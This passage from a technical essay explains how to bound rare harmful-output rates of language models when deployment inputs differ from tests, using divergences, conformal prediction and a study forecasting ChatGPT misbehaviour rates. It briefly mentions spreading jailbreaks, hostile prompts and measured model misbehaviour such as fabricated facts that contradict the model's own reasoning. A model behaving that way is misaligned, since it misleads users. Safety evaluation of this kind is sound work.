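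0.0005 × 19.99² + 0.9995 × 0.01² = 0.20.

For the two coins, the same quantity is (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)). Setting this to 0.2 gives

q = p + √( 0.2 × p(1 − p) ) = 0.01% + 0.45% = 0.46%.

(Some authors halve the chi-squared divergence and would report this shift as 0.1, so it pays to check the definition before using a published limit.)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy, is the average of ln v over the deployment distribution:

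0.0105 × ln 20.99 + 0.9895 × ln 0.99 = 0.0319 − 0.0099 = 0.022.

The worst rate solves

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) = 0.022,

which has no neat solution. Trial and error gives q = 0.68%.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give any one event. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent definition: the smallest share of inputs one must replace to turn the first distribution into the second. In the running example, the group's share rises from 0.05% to 1.05%, so the total variation is 0.01. If all the replacements are harmful, q is p plus 1 percentage point, or about 1.0%.

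All four figures are correct, although they describe one shift and range from 0.21% to 1.0%. Each measure captures only part of the information about the shift, so its bound must also cover other shifts of the same size. A shift with a chi-squared divergence of 0.2 can make harmful outputs 46 times as common. Under the Kullback–Leibler limit they can become 68 times as common, and under the total-variation limit 101 times. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) explains the difference between the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler figures. Because its penalty is squared, the chi-squared divergence penalizes putting a very large weight on a small group more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence does.

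### Why rare harms are so sensitive

The same shift would matter little for a model with a 5% error rate. The extra inputs make up 1% of deployment, so even if the model got every one wrong, the rate would rise to just under 6%. A rate of 0.01% could rise to about 1%, roughly a hundred times its starting value.

| What the developer assumes about the shift | Worst rate if the test bound is 5% | If it is 0.01% | If it is 0.0001% |
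|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio 21 | 100% | 0.21% | 0.0021% |
| Chi-squared divergence 0.2 | 14.7% | 0.46% | 0.045% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence 0.022 | 10.2% | 0.68% | 0.31% |
| Total variation 0.01 | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The ranking of the bounds reverses between the first column of results and the other two. At 5%, total variation gives the best bound, and the largest ratio gives no useful bound because 21 × 5% is more than 100%. For rare harms, the largest ratio is the most useful measure.

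This affects which results a tester can use from the statistical literature, where 5% is a common target. Pournaderi shows that the largest ratio is too pessimistic at that level, and instead uses the average ratio over the 5% of the deployment population where the ratio is highest. In the running example, that average is only 5.2. But the group makes up 1.05% of deployment, so the average over any smaller share is 21, the same as the largest ratio, and there is no improvement.

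Engineers have had the same problem with buffer overflows, and insurers with catastrophic losses. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, note that a standard bound on the relative change in a probability p grows like 1/√p, and call the bound "rather useless" for rare events. The chi-squared formula behaves the same way. A shift of 0.2 can add at most 1.9 times the starting rate when that rate is 5%, but up to 45 times at 0.01% and 447 times at one in a million.

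Their alternative uses the Rényi divergence, a generalization of relative entropy that *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) had already applied to rare events. It depends on the average of v raised to a power α, so a higher α gives more weight to the largest ratios. The bound amounts to

q ≤ ( E_P[v^α] )^(1/α) × p^(1 − 1/α), for any α above 1.

In the running example with p = 0.01%, the bound is 0.38% for α = 3 and 0.25% for α = 10. As α grows without limit, the bound falls toward 0.21%, the value given by the largest ratio. Dupuis and colleagues consider this limiting bound crude because a moderate α often gives a lower one, but no finite α does in this example.

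A larger test can make up for the shift under some assumptions but not others. If no ratio exceeds 21, a developer needs about 629,000 outputs without harm to certify a deployment rate of at most 0.01%, which is 21 times the original number. If the developer assumes only that the chi-squared divergence is at most 0.2, the number rises to about 60 million. With the Kullback–Leibler limit it is around 10^100, more than any test could include. With the total-variation limit, even an infinite test would leave a bound of 1%.

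### Bounds that assume only a limit on the shift

Cauchois and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general method called robust validation, which makes the claim about a model more cautious without changing the model. The worst-case percentile after a shift equals a higher percentile of the original test scores. Suppose a tester wants a severity limit that still covers 95% of outputs after a shift with a chi-squared divergence of 0.2. The limit then has to cover 99.14% of outputs in the test distribution. Under Wilks's method, the tester sets the limit at the highest of 346 scores, whereas 59 scores would be enough without a shift.

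Experiments by Cauchois and colleagues show that even careful replication of a test set produces a shift large enough to matter. Other researchers had rebuilt the test sets of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures, and published models made 50–100% more errors on the new images. For each image, Cauchois and colleagues computed a set of labels that should include the right one 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet. On the new images, the standard sets included it only 88% and 80% of the time. The robust sets included it more often and were not much larger.

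Weber and colleagues bound a model's error rate directly, which is closer to what a harm test needs. They treat the model as a black box, so the method works for any model, and they measure the shift by the Hellinger distance,

H = √( ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² ),

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If H is at most ρ, and ρ is not too large, the worst error rate is

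q = p + 2(1 − ρ²) √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) √(p(1 − p)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2p).

In the running example ρ is 0.057. The three terms are 0.01%, 0.16% and 0.64%. Their sum, 0.81%, lies between the Kullback–Leibler and total-variation results. To check their bounds, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 altered mixes of classes for CIFAR-10 and for a set of Yelp reviews, some with classes that the original mix lacked. The bounds held, with a clear gap between them and the measured errors. This gap is expected because random changes are unlikely to produce the worst case.

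Both methods assume a limit on how far the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes shifts, so in principle they also cover changes in the model's behavior. For harm rates, though, this comes close to assuming the conclusion. A developer who assumes that this distribution shifts by at most 1% in total variation has already assumed that the harmful-output rate rises by at most one percentage point.

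To allow for deployment inputs that the test can't draw, a bound needs a measure of shift that stays finite when they appear. The chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences are infinite if deployment includes any such input, so a finite limit on either one rules new inputs out. Aolaritei and colleagues criticize the whole family of divergences behind *Robust Validation* on this ground. The criticism doesn't apply to total variation or the Hellinger distance, which stay finite and count new inputs according to their share of deployment.

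Aolaritei and colleagues combine two allowances. The first lets every input change by up to a small distance ε, and is meant to cover small differences in sensor readings. The second lets a share ρ of inputs change in any way, and is meant to cover changes in the population. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses only the first allowance and adds the assumed distance directly to the threshold.

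The combination is easy to apply to severity scores. The earlier test of 299 scores bounded the share of outputs scoring above 62 at 1%. If each score can drift up by at most 5 points, at most 1% of outputs will score above 67. If another 1% of outputs can also be replaced by anything, at most 2% will score above 67. Scores may drift by more than that in practice, since rewording alone substantially changed some of the harm rates that Angell and colleagues estimated.

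Two other recent papers use total variation alone. *When Environments Shift* (2026), on safe planning, includes the rule that a limit covering a share β of cases before a shift of size r covers at least β − r afterwards. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the same subtraction works for a guarantee for the sample in hand. Its formula also subtracts a general allowance for sampling error, √(ln(2/δ)/(2c)), where c is the number of samples and δ is the permitted chance of error. For 30,000 samples and 95% confidence, that allowance is 0.78 percentage points. For rare harms, it is much better to add the 1% to the Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.01%.

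### No bound covers every shift

When inputs vary continuously, no finite sample can give a useful bound that holds under every covariate shift, even if the model's behavior stays fixed. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (Hore and Barber, 2024) explains why. One possible deployment is a population in which everybody sends the same input, so the guarantee would have to hold for each input separately. For harmful outputs, the worst shift sends all traffic to the prompt most likely to produce harm. A milder version of this shift happens whenever a working jailbreak spreads on a forum.

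Adapting the bound to the inputs seen in deployment doesn't make it useful if it must hold under every possible covariate shift. Qiu and colleagues study a tester who has labeled data from the test distribution and unlabeled inputs from deployment, and who knows that the shift is a covariate shift but not what form it takes. The tester wants a prediction set, a range of outcomes for each input, that misses at most 5% of deployment outcomes, with 95% confidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that if a method achieves this for every possible covariate shift, each possible outcome must lie in the set at least 90% of the time (100% minus the two 5% error levels). If outcomes are severity scores from 0 to 100, this applies even to scores just below 100, so an upper limit with this guarantee must be near 100 for about nine inputs in ten, regardless of the model's behavior.

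Unlabeled deployment inputs may not reveal how the mix has changed, as a toy case shows. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into extremely narrow stripes, colored black or white at random. The model's outputs are harmful on black stripes and harmless on white ones. Nearly all test inputs fall on white stripes, and nearly all deployment inputs fall on black ones. If the stripes are narrow enough, no two of the sampled inputs share a stripe, and both samples look evenly spread from 0 to 1. The tester sees 30,000 harmless outputs and no sign of a shift, while the harmful-output rate in deployment is close to 100%.

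A guarantee for all shifts has to cover even this contrived pattern, which real users don't produce. Qiu and colleagues therefore settle for an asymptotic guarantee, in which the confidence approaches the stated level as the amount of data grows. They do not rule out a finite-sample bound under an extra assumption. The likelihood ratio on the black stripes in the toy case is enormous, so assuming a maximum ratio of 21 would exclude that case. A developer who could justify that assumption with evidence from outside the test would still have a valid bound.

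### Where could the limit come from?

Cauchois and colleagues call choosing a suitable limit a longstanding problem. Randomly splitting the prompts into two halves and comparing them doesn't help, because a random split makes them alike. Cauchois and colleagues propose looking for large parts of the existing data on which the model does unusually badly, and setting the limit so that the claim would still hold if deployment consisted only of one of these parts. In one experiment, each part had to include at least a third of the data.

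This is sensible when errors are common. But when a test finds no harmful outputs, the model does equally well on every part of the data, so the method gives no reason to allow for any shift. The group in the running example is also only 0.05% of the test, far too small for a search among thirds of the data to isolate.

In another experiment, on nine regression datasets, Cauchois and colleagues set the limit at roughly the median size of the shifts they were going to apply. This often restored the intended coverage, but about half of the shifts exceeded the limit. A developer who set a limit this way from past releases should expect the next shift to exceed it about half the time.

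Once the model is in use, the developer can try to measure the shift from logs, which is necessary for corrections that use measured ratios. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating divergences from data remains largely an open problem for realistic cases. The largest ratio is particularly hard to measure. Pournaderi warns that the highest ratio in a sample is not a certified maximum, since an input with a higher one may not have appeared yet.

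A limit on total variation is probably the easiest to defend, because it concerns a share of traffic, which a developer can partly control. The developer could release the model only to customers whose past conversations supplied the test inputs, or restrict unfamiliar languages and uses to 1% of requests. This would give the limit some basis, though it wouldn't prove that the remaining 99% of requests match the test inputs.

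Using total variation also requires the developer to know less about the shift. Suppose the group had been 0.005% of the test inputs instead of 0.05%, and again gained an extra 1% of deployment. The largest ratio would be 201 instead of 21 and the chi-squared divergence 2 instead of 0.2, but the total variation would still be 0.01. In a test of 30,000 outputs, the group would supply about 15 outputs at 0.05% and one or two at 0.005%. A developer who hasn't thought of the group in advance is unlikely to notice it in either case, and the bound they can still defend is the total variation bound of 1.0%, which allows 10 million harmful outputs in a billion.

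## Can the bound be corrected when the change in inputs can be measured?

A developer who knows which inputs become more common in deployment, and by how much, can get a tighter bound than the total-variation bound of 1.0%. In the running example, a test of 30,000 outputs found no harm. One group's share of the inputs rises from 0.05% in the test to 1.05% in deployment, a likelihood ratio of about 21. Better analysis of the same test lowers the bound on the deployment rate to 0.21% at best. Testing more outputs from the group lowers it to about 0.01%.

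### Multiplying by 21, or discarding most of the test

The simplest correction is to divide the target deployment rate by the largest ratio and certify that the test rate is at most the result. With a largest ratio of 21, certifying a deployment rate of at most 1% requires certifying a test rate of at most 1%/21, or 0.048%, which takes about 6,300 outputs, all harmless, instead of 299. Conversely, if all 30,000 outputs in a test are harmless, the deployment bound is 21 × 0.01%, or 0.21%.

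Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, propose a method that uses the ratio of every input and not only the largest one. It relies on rejection sampling, an old technique for turning a sample from one distribution into a sample from another:

1. Compute the likelihood ratio v of each test input.
2. Keep each output with probability v/21 and discard the others.
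3. Apply the Clopper–Pearson method to the outputs that remain.

In the running example, the tester keeps all 15 or so outputs from the group, and keeps each of the others with probability 0.99/20.99, or 4.7%. About 1,430 outputs remain. The group makes up 1.05% of them, as it does in deployment, so the remaining outputs are a random sample from the deployment distribution. If none is harmful, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1,430), which is again 0.21%, because making the sample 21 times smaller raises the bound about as much as multiplying it by 21.

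The two methods can give different bounds once the test finds harm. Suppose ten of the 30,000 outputs are harmful and all ten lie outside the group. Multiplying the test bound by 21 gives 1.2%, which allows for all the harmful outputs becoming 21 times as common. Under rejection sampling, each of the ten has a 4.7% chance of staying in the sample. The bound is 0.21% if none stays (a 62% chance) and 0.33% if exactly one does (a 31% chance). If all ten had come from the group, the tester would keep every one, and the bound would be about 1.2% under either method.

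Rejection sampling discards outputs at random, so two analysts with the same data can reach different bounds. Pournaderi repeated the procedure 300 times on one fixed sample of 5,000 scores, with the same shift as in the running example, each time computing a limit meant to cover at least 95% of deployment. The limits actually covered between 93.3% and 98.8%. The guarantee allows for this variation, but only if the analyst runs the random step once, rather than repeating it until the bound looks low.

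### Why no analysis of the clean test gets below 0.21%

A model might respond harmfully to 19.9% of the group's inputs and to no others. Its harmful-output rate would be 0.00995% in the test distribution, so slightly more than 5% of tests with 30,000 outputs would find no harmful outputs. Its rate in deployment would be 0.209%. A method that gave a bound below 0.209% after every such test would be wrong about this model more than 5% of the time, so it wouldn't have 95% confidence.

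This argument applies to any weighting method. The test contains only about 15 outputs from the group, and weighting them more heavily adds no information about how the model treats that group.

### Weighting every output

More elaborate methods keep the whole sample and weight each output by its ratio. They were designed for severity limits and error rates of several percent, where they have an advantage.

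Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction in 2019. To find a severity limit that covers 95% of deployment outputs, the tester sorts the test scores from lowest to highest and raises the limit until the outputs at or below it carry 95% of the total weight. In the running example, the group's 15 outputs carry 1.05% of the weight. The method also gives the next deployment input a weight and treats its unknown score as infinitely high, as a precaution.

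That precaution matters if the tester wants to cover 99.99% of outputs. An input from the group carries 0.07% of the total weight, more than the 0.01% that the limit may leave uncovered, so the method gives no finite limit for the group. It still gives a finite limit for everyone else, because an ordinary input carries only 0.003% of the weight.

Weighted conformal prediction also guarantees coverage only on average over samples. In Pournaderi's simulations, weighted limits without a safety margin covered too little of the deployment distribution for about half the samples.

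In 2025, Almeida and colleagues proposed importance-weighted learn-then-test, a method that gives a guarantee for the sample in hand. For each candidate limit, an output has a loss of v if its score exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The average of this loss over the test distribution equals the share of deployment outputs above the limit. The tester can therefore use any valid test for the mean of a bounded quantity, starting with the highest limit and moving down until a limit fails the test.

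With harm labels, a harmful output has a loss of v and a harmless one has a loss of 0, so every loss in the clean test is 0. But the statistical test has to allow for a possible loss of 21. One common choice, the Hoeffding–Bentkus test, gives a bound of 0.21%, and another, based on the empirical Bernstein inequality, gives 0.60%.

### Pournaderi's certificate

Pournaderi adds a safety margin to the weighted limit and proves how large it has to be. Let α be the share of deployment outputs that the limit may miss, and m the number of test scores. The tester sets the limit at the weighted percentile 1 − α + γ, where γ is the margin. For α up to 50% and γ below α, the probability that the limit misses more than α is at most

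exp( −mγ² / [ 2α²K² + 2(1 − 2α + 2γ)αA + ⅔(αB + γ)γ ] ).

B is the largest ratio, K² is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, and A is the average ratio over the share α of deployment where the ratio is highest. The tester chooses the γ that makes this probability 5%.

The proof uses the fact that a limit which misses too much must lie below a fixed percentile of the deployment scores. That can happen only if the test scores below this percentile carry too much weight. Their excess weight is a sum of independent terms, one for each output, so Bernstein's inequality bounds the chance that it is far from its mean. How much the sum varies depends mainly on the ratios of the outputs above the limit. Those outputs make up a share α of deployment and, in the worst case, have the highest ratios. The main term therefore contains the average A, and the maximum B appears only in a smaller term.

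With 30,000 scores and α = 5%, the average A is 5.2 and the margin is 0.70 percentage points, so the tester uses the weighted 95.7th percentile. Replacing the average with the maximum would raise the margin to about 1.4 points. Rejection sampling needs a margin of about 1 point, because the tester may allow only 57 (4.0%) of the 1,430 remaining scores to exceed the limit.

For small α and 95% confidence, a large-sample approximation gives Pournaderi's certificate a smaller margin than rejection sampling if A is below roughly 0.45 × B. In the running example, A is a quarter of B. Rejection sampling tends to have the smaller margin when high ratios are common in deployment. On four real datasets with artificial shifts, where A was 47–89% of B, Pournaderi got the lowest limits from rejection sampling with the highest ratios capped.

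Pournaderi also simulated the shift in the running example, but set the limits on a prediction error instead of a severity score. The first two columns of results below show how high each limit is relative to a weighted limit with no margin. The last column comes from applying each method to 30,000 harmless outputs.

| Method | Extra height at α = 5%, 2,000 scores | Extra height at α = 5%, 20,000 scores | Bound after 30,000 harmless outputs |
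|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling by the largest ratio | 99% | 82% | 0.21% |
| Rejection sampling | 37% | 8% | 0.21% |
| Weighted learn-then-test (Hoeffding–Bentkus) | 57% | 11% | 0.21% |
| Pournaderi's certificate | 23% | 5% | 0.42% |
| Total-variation allowance | 12% | 7% | 1.0% |

Scaling by the largest ratio is by far the worst method at the 5% level, but no method in the table does better on the clean test. This is because A is lower than B only if α is larger than the group's share of deployment. At α = 0.01% the two are equal, and the formula requires a margin of 0.065 percentage points, so the tester would have to use a percentile above 100. The lowest deployment rate the certificate can support with 30,000 outputs is 0.42%.

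Capping the ratios doesn't help with rare harms either. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) fits a ratio that can't exceed a chosen cap and aims for slightly higher coverage to make up for the part cut off. In the running example, a cap of 5 cuts off 0.8 percentage points of the deployment distribution. A tester can accept that with an error target of 5%, but a target of 0.01% would require a cap of at least 20.8, which would barely limit the ratios.

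### Testing the group separately

Since the weak point is the 15 outputs, the obvious remedy is to test more of them. Suppose the tester draws another 3,000 inputs from the group and the model answers all of them harmlessly. The deployment rate is still 0.99 × r(P) + 0.01 × h_A, where h_A is the group's own harmful-output rate. Dividing the 5% error equally between the two tests gives:

1. From the 30,000 outputs, r(P) is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/30,000), or 0.0123%.
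2. From the 3,000 outputs, h_A is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/3,000), or 0.123%.
3. The deployment rate is therefore at most 0.99 × 0.0123% + 0.01 × 0.123%, or 0.0134%.

With 10% more outputs, the tester has lowered the bound from 0.21% to about 0.013%. One harmful output among the 3,000 added outputs would raise it only to 0.0140%. The extra test would almost certainly find a serious problem in the group. A model that answers 10% of the group's inputs harmfully has a 22% chance of passing the original test, but 29 outputs from the group have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful output.

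Dividing the error is simple but slightly wasteful. A tester who decides in advance to certify the model only if every output is harmless can use a stricter calculation. Split the inputs into groups, and let w_g be a group's share of deployment, n_g the number of its outputs in the test and h_g its harmful-output rate. The chance that the whole test comes out clean is at most exp(−Σ n_g h_g), which is below 5% if the sum exceeds 3. The deployment rate Σ w_g h_g is at most the same sum times the largest value of w_g/n_g. After a clean test, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

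r(Q) ≤ 3 × max( w_g / n_g ).

In the original test, the group has a w of 1.05% and an n of about 15, which gives the earlier 0.21%. With 3,015 outputs from the group, its term falls to 0.001%, and the largest term is the one for everyone else, 3 × 98.95% / 29,985, or 0.0099%. About 300 extra outputs would be enough to bring the bound down to about 0.01%, because the group would then make up the same share of the test as of deployment. With 3,000 extra, the tester doesn't need to know the group's future share precisely, because the group could grow to 10% of deployment and the bound would still be 0.01%.

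A tester who isn't sure which group will grow can test many of them. Suppose there are 100 candidate groups, none of which should exceed 1% of deployment. Testing 300 outputs from each takes another 30,000 outputs. If none are harmful, the test supports a bound of 0.01% however the traffic is divided among the groups.

All of this requires the tester to think of the group beforehand, to have some limit on its future share, and to be able to sample its inputs as they will occur in deployment. Three thousand questions that evaluators imagine nurses would ask aren't a random sample of what nurses do ask, and any difference between the two is a new shift inside the group. The total-variation bound still applies to a group that nobody has thought of.

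### Learning the ratios from unlabeled inputs

The weighted methods assume that the tester knows the ratio of each input. Usually the tester has to estimate it from two collections of inputs, one from the test and one from deployment, neither of which needs harm labels. A common approach is to mix equal numbers of both and train a classifier to predict which collection an input came from. If the classifier gives a probability c that the input came from deployment, the estimated ratio is

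v = c / (1 − c).

In the running example, a perfect classifier would give 95.5% for the group's inputs and 49.7% for the others. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) notes that any classifier that outputs probabilities can be used, but leaves the effect of estimation errors to later research.

High ratios are very sensitive to these probabilities. If the classifier gave the group 97.7% instead of 95.5%, the estimated ratio would double to 42. Even a tester who could recognize every member of the group might estimate the ratio badly, because the number of rare inputs in a sample varies by chance. A sample of 30,000 test inputs usually contains between 8 and 23 from the group, while 30,000 deployment inputs contain about 315. The estimated ratio would then usually be between 14 and 39. Multiplying the test bound by it would give 0.14% to 0.39%, and any result below 0.21% would be too low.

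Park and colleagues account for this uncertainty by using an interval for each ratio instead of a single value, then choosing a limit that holds for every combination of ratios within the intervals. In experiments on image classification, their method met its error target under all nine shifts, while none of the existing methods they compared did. But the intervals are guaranteed only if both distributions are smooth, meaning that similar inputs have similar probabilities.

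Using a single estimate for each ratio adds an error. Pournaderi shows that the share of deployment outputs above the limit can exceed the target by up to Δ, the largest gap between the true distribution of deployment scores and the one implied by the estimated ratios. The tester can't determine Δ from the test data, because the data would look the same if the estimated ratios were correct.

In one of Pournaderi's simulations, the true maximum ratio was 4.07, and the tester trained a simple classifier of the correct form on 250 to 4,000 inputs from each distribution. Δ was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, close to the smallest difference the simulation could measure. That is negligible compared with the simulation's 10% error target, but it is 20 to 50 times a harmful-output rate of 0.01%. A more flexible estimator had a similar Δ but estimated the maximum ratio as 36, so the required margin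 exceeded the entire 10% target.

Pournaderi's certificate also requires the values of A and K², which depend on how often high ratios occur. In the running example with 5,000 scores, the limit is 12% higher than the limit with no margin if the tester has the exact values. If the tester estimates them from unlabeled test inputs, the limit is 36% higher with 10,000 inputs and 15% higher with a million.

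Testers often estimate the ratios from the same inputs they test on, which makes the weights and the scores depend on each other. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, finds that this does little harm in large samples and can even make the limit less variable than the true ratios would. The result applies to ratio models with a fixed number of parameters and gives no finite-sample guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a bound for known ratios and says that estimated ratios would require further control of their errors.

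### Why ratios for free text are fragile

Hardly any text prompt occurs twice, so the tester can't count how often each one appears in the test and in deployment. The classifier has to work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It then estimates ratios for regions of similar prompts, and these estimates can be wrong in several ways.

The embedding may place the group's prompts close to harmless ones. A question about a medicine looks much the same whether a nurse or a person in crisis asks it, so the classifier would give both a ratio near 1 and the correction would miss the shift. In the running example, the tester would again have the uncorrected bound of 0.01%, while the true rate could be 0.21%.

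A classifier can also separate the two collections too well. Deployment prompts may mention recent events, contain more typing errors or include pasted documents, and any of these can reveal where a prompt came from. The estimated ratios then become extremely large for deployment-like prompts and nearly zero for the rest, even if these features don't affect how safely the model answers. Rejection sampling would leave almost nothing to test. The tester could remove such features before training the classifier, but would first have to know that they don't affect harm.

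### Tests on language models

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) tested a correction of this kind on a chatbot. Its method chooses system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that keep a measure of harm below a set level. The experiments on toxic replies used Flan-T5-XXL, an 11.3-billion-parameter model that is old and weak by current standards. A classifier called Detoxify scored the toxicity of each reply.

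For the shift experiment, the researchers fixed one system prompt and took 40,000 scored examples from a dataset of ordinary requests to an assistant. The deployment distribution was a set of 38,961 prompts written by people trying to draw out harmful answers, and the method used no scores for these. They wanted an upper bound on the median toxicity of the answers to these hostile prompts.

They trained a classifier on embeddings with about 10% of the data and derived an interval for each ratio. They used the midpoints of these intervals to apply rejection sampling to the scored examples, bounded the toxicity of the remaining examples, and then raised the bound to allow for the width of the intervals. They allowed a 5% chance of error for the intervals and another 5% for the toxicity bound, so the overall confidence is 90%.

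Without the correction, the bound on the median was 0.00078. The true median on held-out hostile prompts was 0.00083, so the bound failed, though only by 6%. The corrected bound was 0.01541, which is valid but almost 19 times the true median. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't very tight, but point out that it still guarantees a low median.

This is one comparison on one pair of datasets, and a median does not measure how toxic the answers above it are. The comparison uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, which covers all percentiles at once. With 36,000 scores, that bound needs a margin of at least 0.6 percentage points, so it could not support a content of 99.99% even without shift.

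*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies question-answering systems that may decline to answer. The operator promises that the system will answer at least a certain share of deployment questions, and that at most a certain share of its answers will be wrong. The paper proves that if the tester knows only an upper limit on the ratios, no method can match the results possible with known ratios, however much data it has.

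They also ran 1,024 simulated settings. With known ratios, their method certified the system in 583 of them, and no certificate was wrong. When the tester had to estimate the ratios, assuming they were constant within groups fixed in advance, the method certified the system in only 8 settings, again with no errors. A plug-in method without a formal guarantee made claims that were wrong significantly more often than allowed in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to NewsQA, which covers news stories, their method produced no certificates. Their later analysis suggested that the system couldn't have met both requirements on NewsQA.

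These methods are meant for testers who can see deployment inputs but can't label the outputs. Zollo and colleagues note that labels might be missing because human annotation is expensive, or because some prompts may be too objectionable to pass to annotators or other models. A tester who has an automated judge and permission to use the logs can often avoid ratios by running the new model on 30,000 inputs drawn at random from deployment and judging the outputs. If none is harmful, the bound of 0.01% applies to the distribution that produced those logs. Before release, however, the only logs come from earlier models, and people may use the new one differently.

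## How closely have rates measured before release matched deployment?

Williams and colleagues used earlier models' logs to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then measured how often they did. Most forecasts were within a factor of two of the measured rate, but one was too low by a factor of 21.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method is called deployment simulation:

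1. Draw conversations at random from the previous model's traffic, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a judge (here the model GPT-5 Thinking) label the reply for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real replies.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories, including extremism, self-harm and "fabricated facts", which means presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. Some categories, such as asking for needless confirmation, are more irritating than harmful, but the same statistical methods apply to them.

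The researchers forecast rates for 20 categories in each of the three releases after GPT-5, which gives 60 forecasts to compare with outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but froze those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

The comparison leaves out ChatGPT users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files. It also uses the same judge before and after release. A judge that misses half of all harmful replies would miss about half in both samples, and the forecast would still look accurate.

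### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

Across the 60 pairs, forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehavior are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate well with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates that Williams and colleagues list give a correlation of 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the outcomes, compared with 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast.

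The simulation did better at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

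Three of the challenging prompts' six failures concern extremism. These prompts drew no extremist replies from any of the four models, so they predicted no change in the rate. In production, the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

Even if the 13 cases were independent, 12 successes would only support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the method is right at least 68% of the time.

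### Last period's rate was as good a forecast

A simple way to forecast a new model's rates is to assume they will equal the old model's. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, and the data didn't support it.

They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a judge finds K cases in N replies and the forecast was p, the score is

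−[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if neither method were really better, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three.

The average depends heavily on a few common behaviors. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.2 had produced 268, and GPT-5.4 later produced 322. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average.

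Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes. But the comparison favors the simulation, because the 11 categories are by definition those where the baseline was off by at least that factor. Before release, the developer doesn't know which categories those will be.

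The history of the preregistration also matters. The team filed its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Having seen the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in the baselines. One was a programming mistake in the estimates from challenging prompts. The other was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both errors had flattered the simulation. Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage:

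| Version of the GPT-5.4 analysis | Categories where the simulation beat the previous rate | Categories where it beat the challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with both errors corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The advantage over challenging prompts barely survives the corrections, and the researchers say that the final figure should not count as confirming their hypothesis. That baseline was also weak, because the team converted scores on challenging prompts into production rates by fitting a line through only three earlier models for each category. For non-violent wrongdoing, the predicted rate was 0.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 11.4.

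### Would a 95% bound have held?

The study forecasts rates and doesn't compute upper bounds, but its figures can be used to check how well such bounds would have held. The GPT-5.4 forecasts use conversations from the GPT-5.2 sample, so each is based on about 200,000 simulated replies. The Clopper–Pearson method gives the approximate bounds below. All figures are per 100,000 replies, so the running example's 0.01% would be 10.

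| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | 95% upper bound | GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
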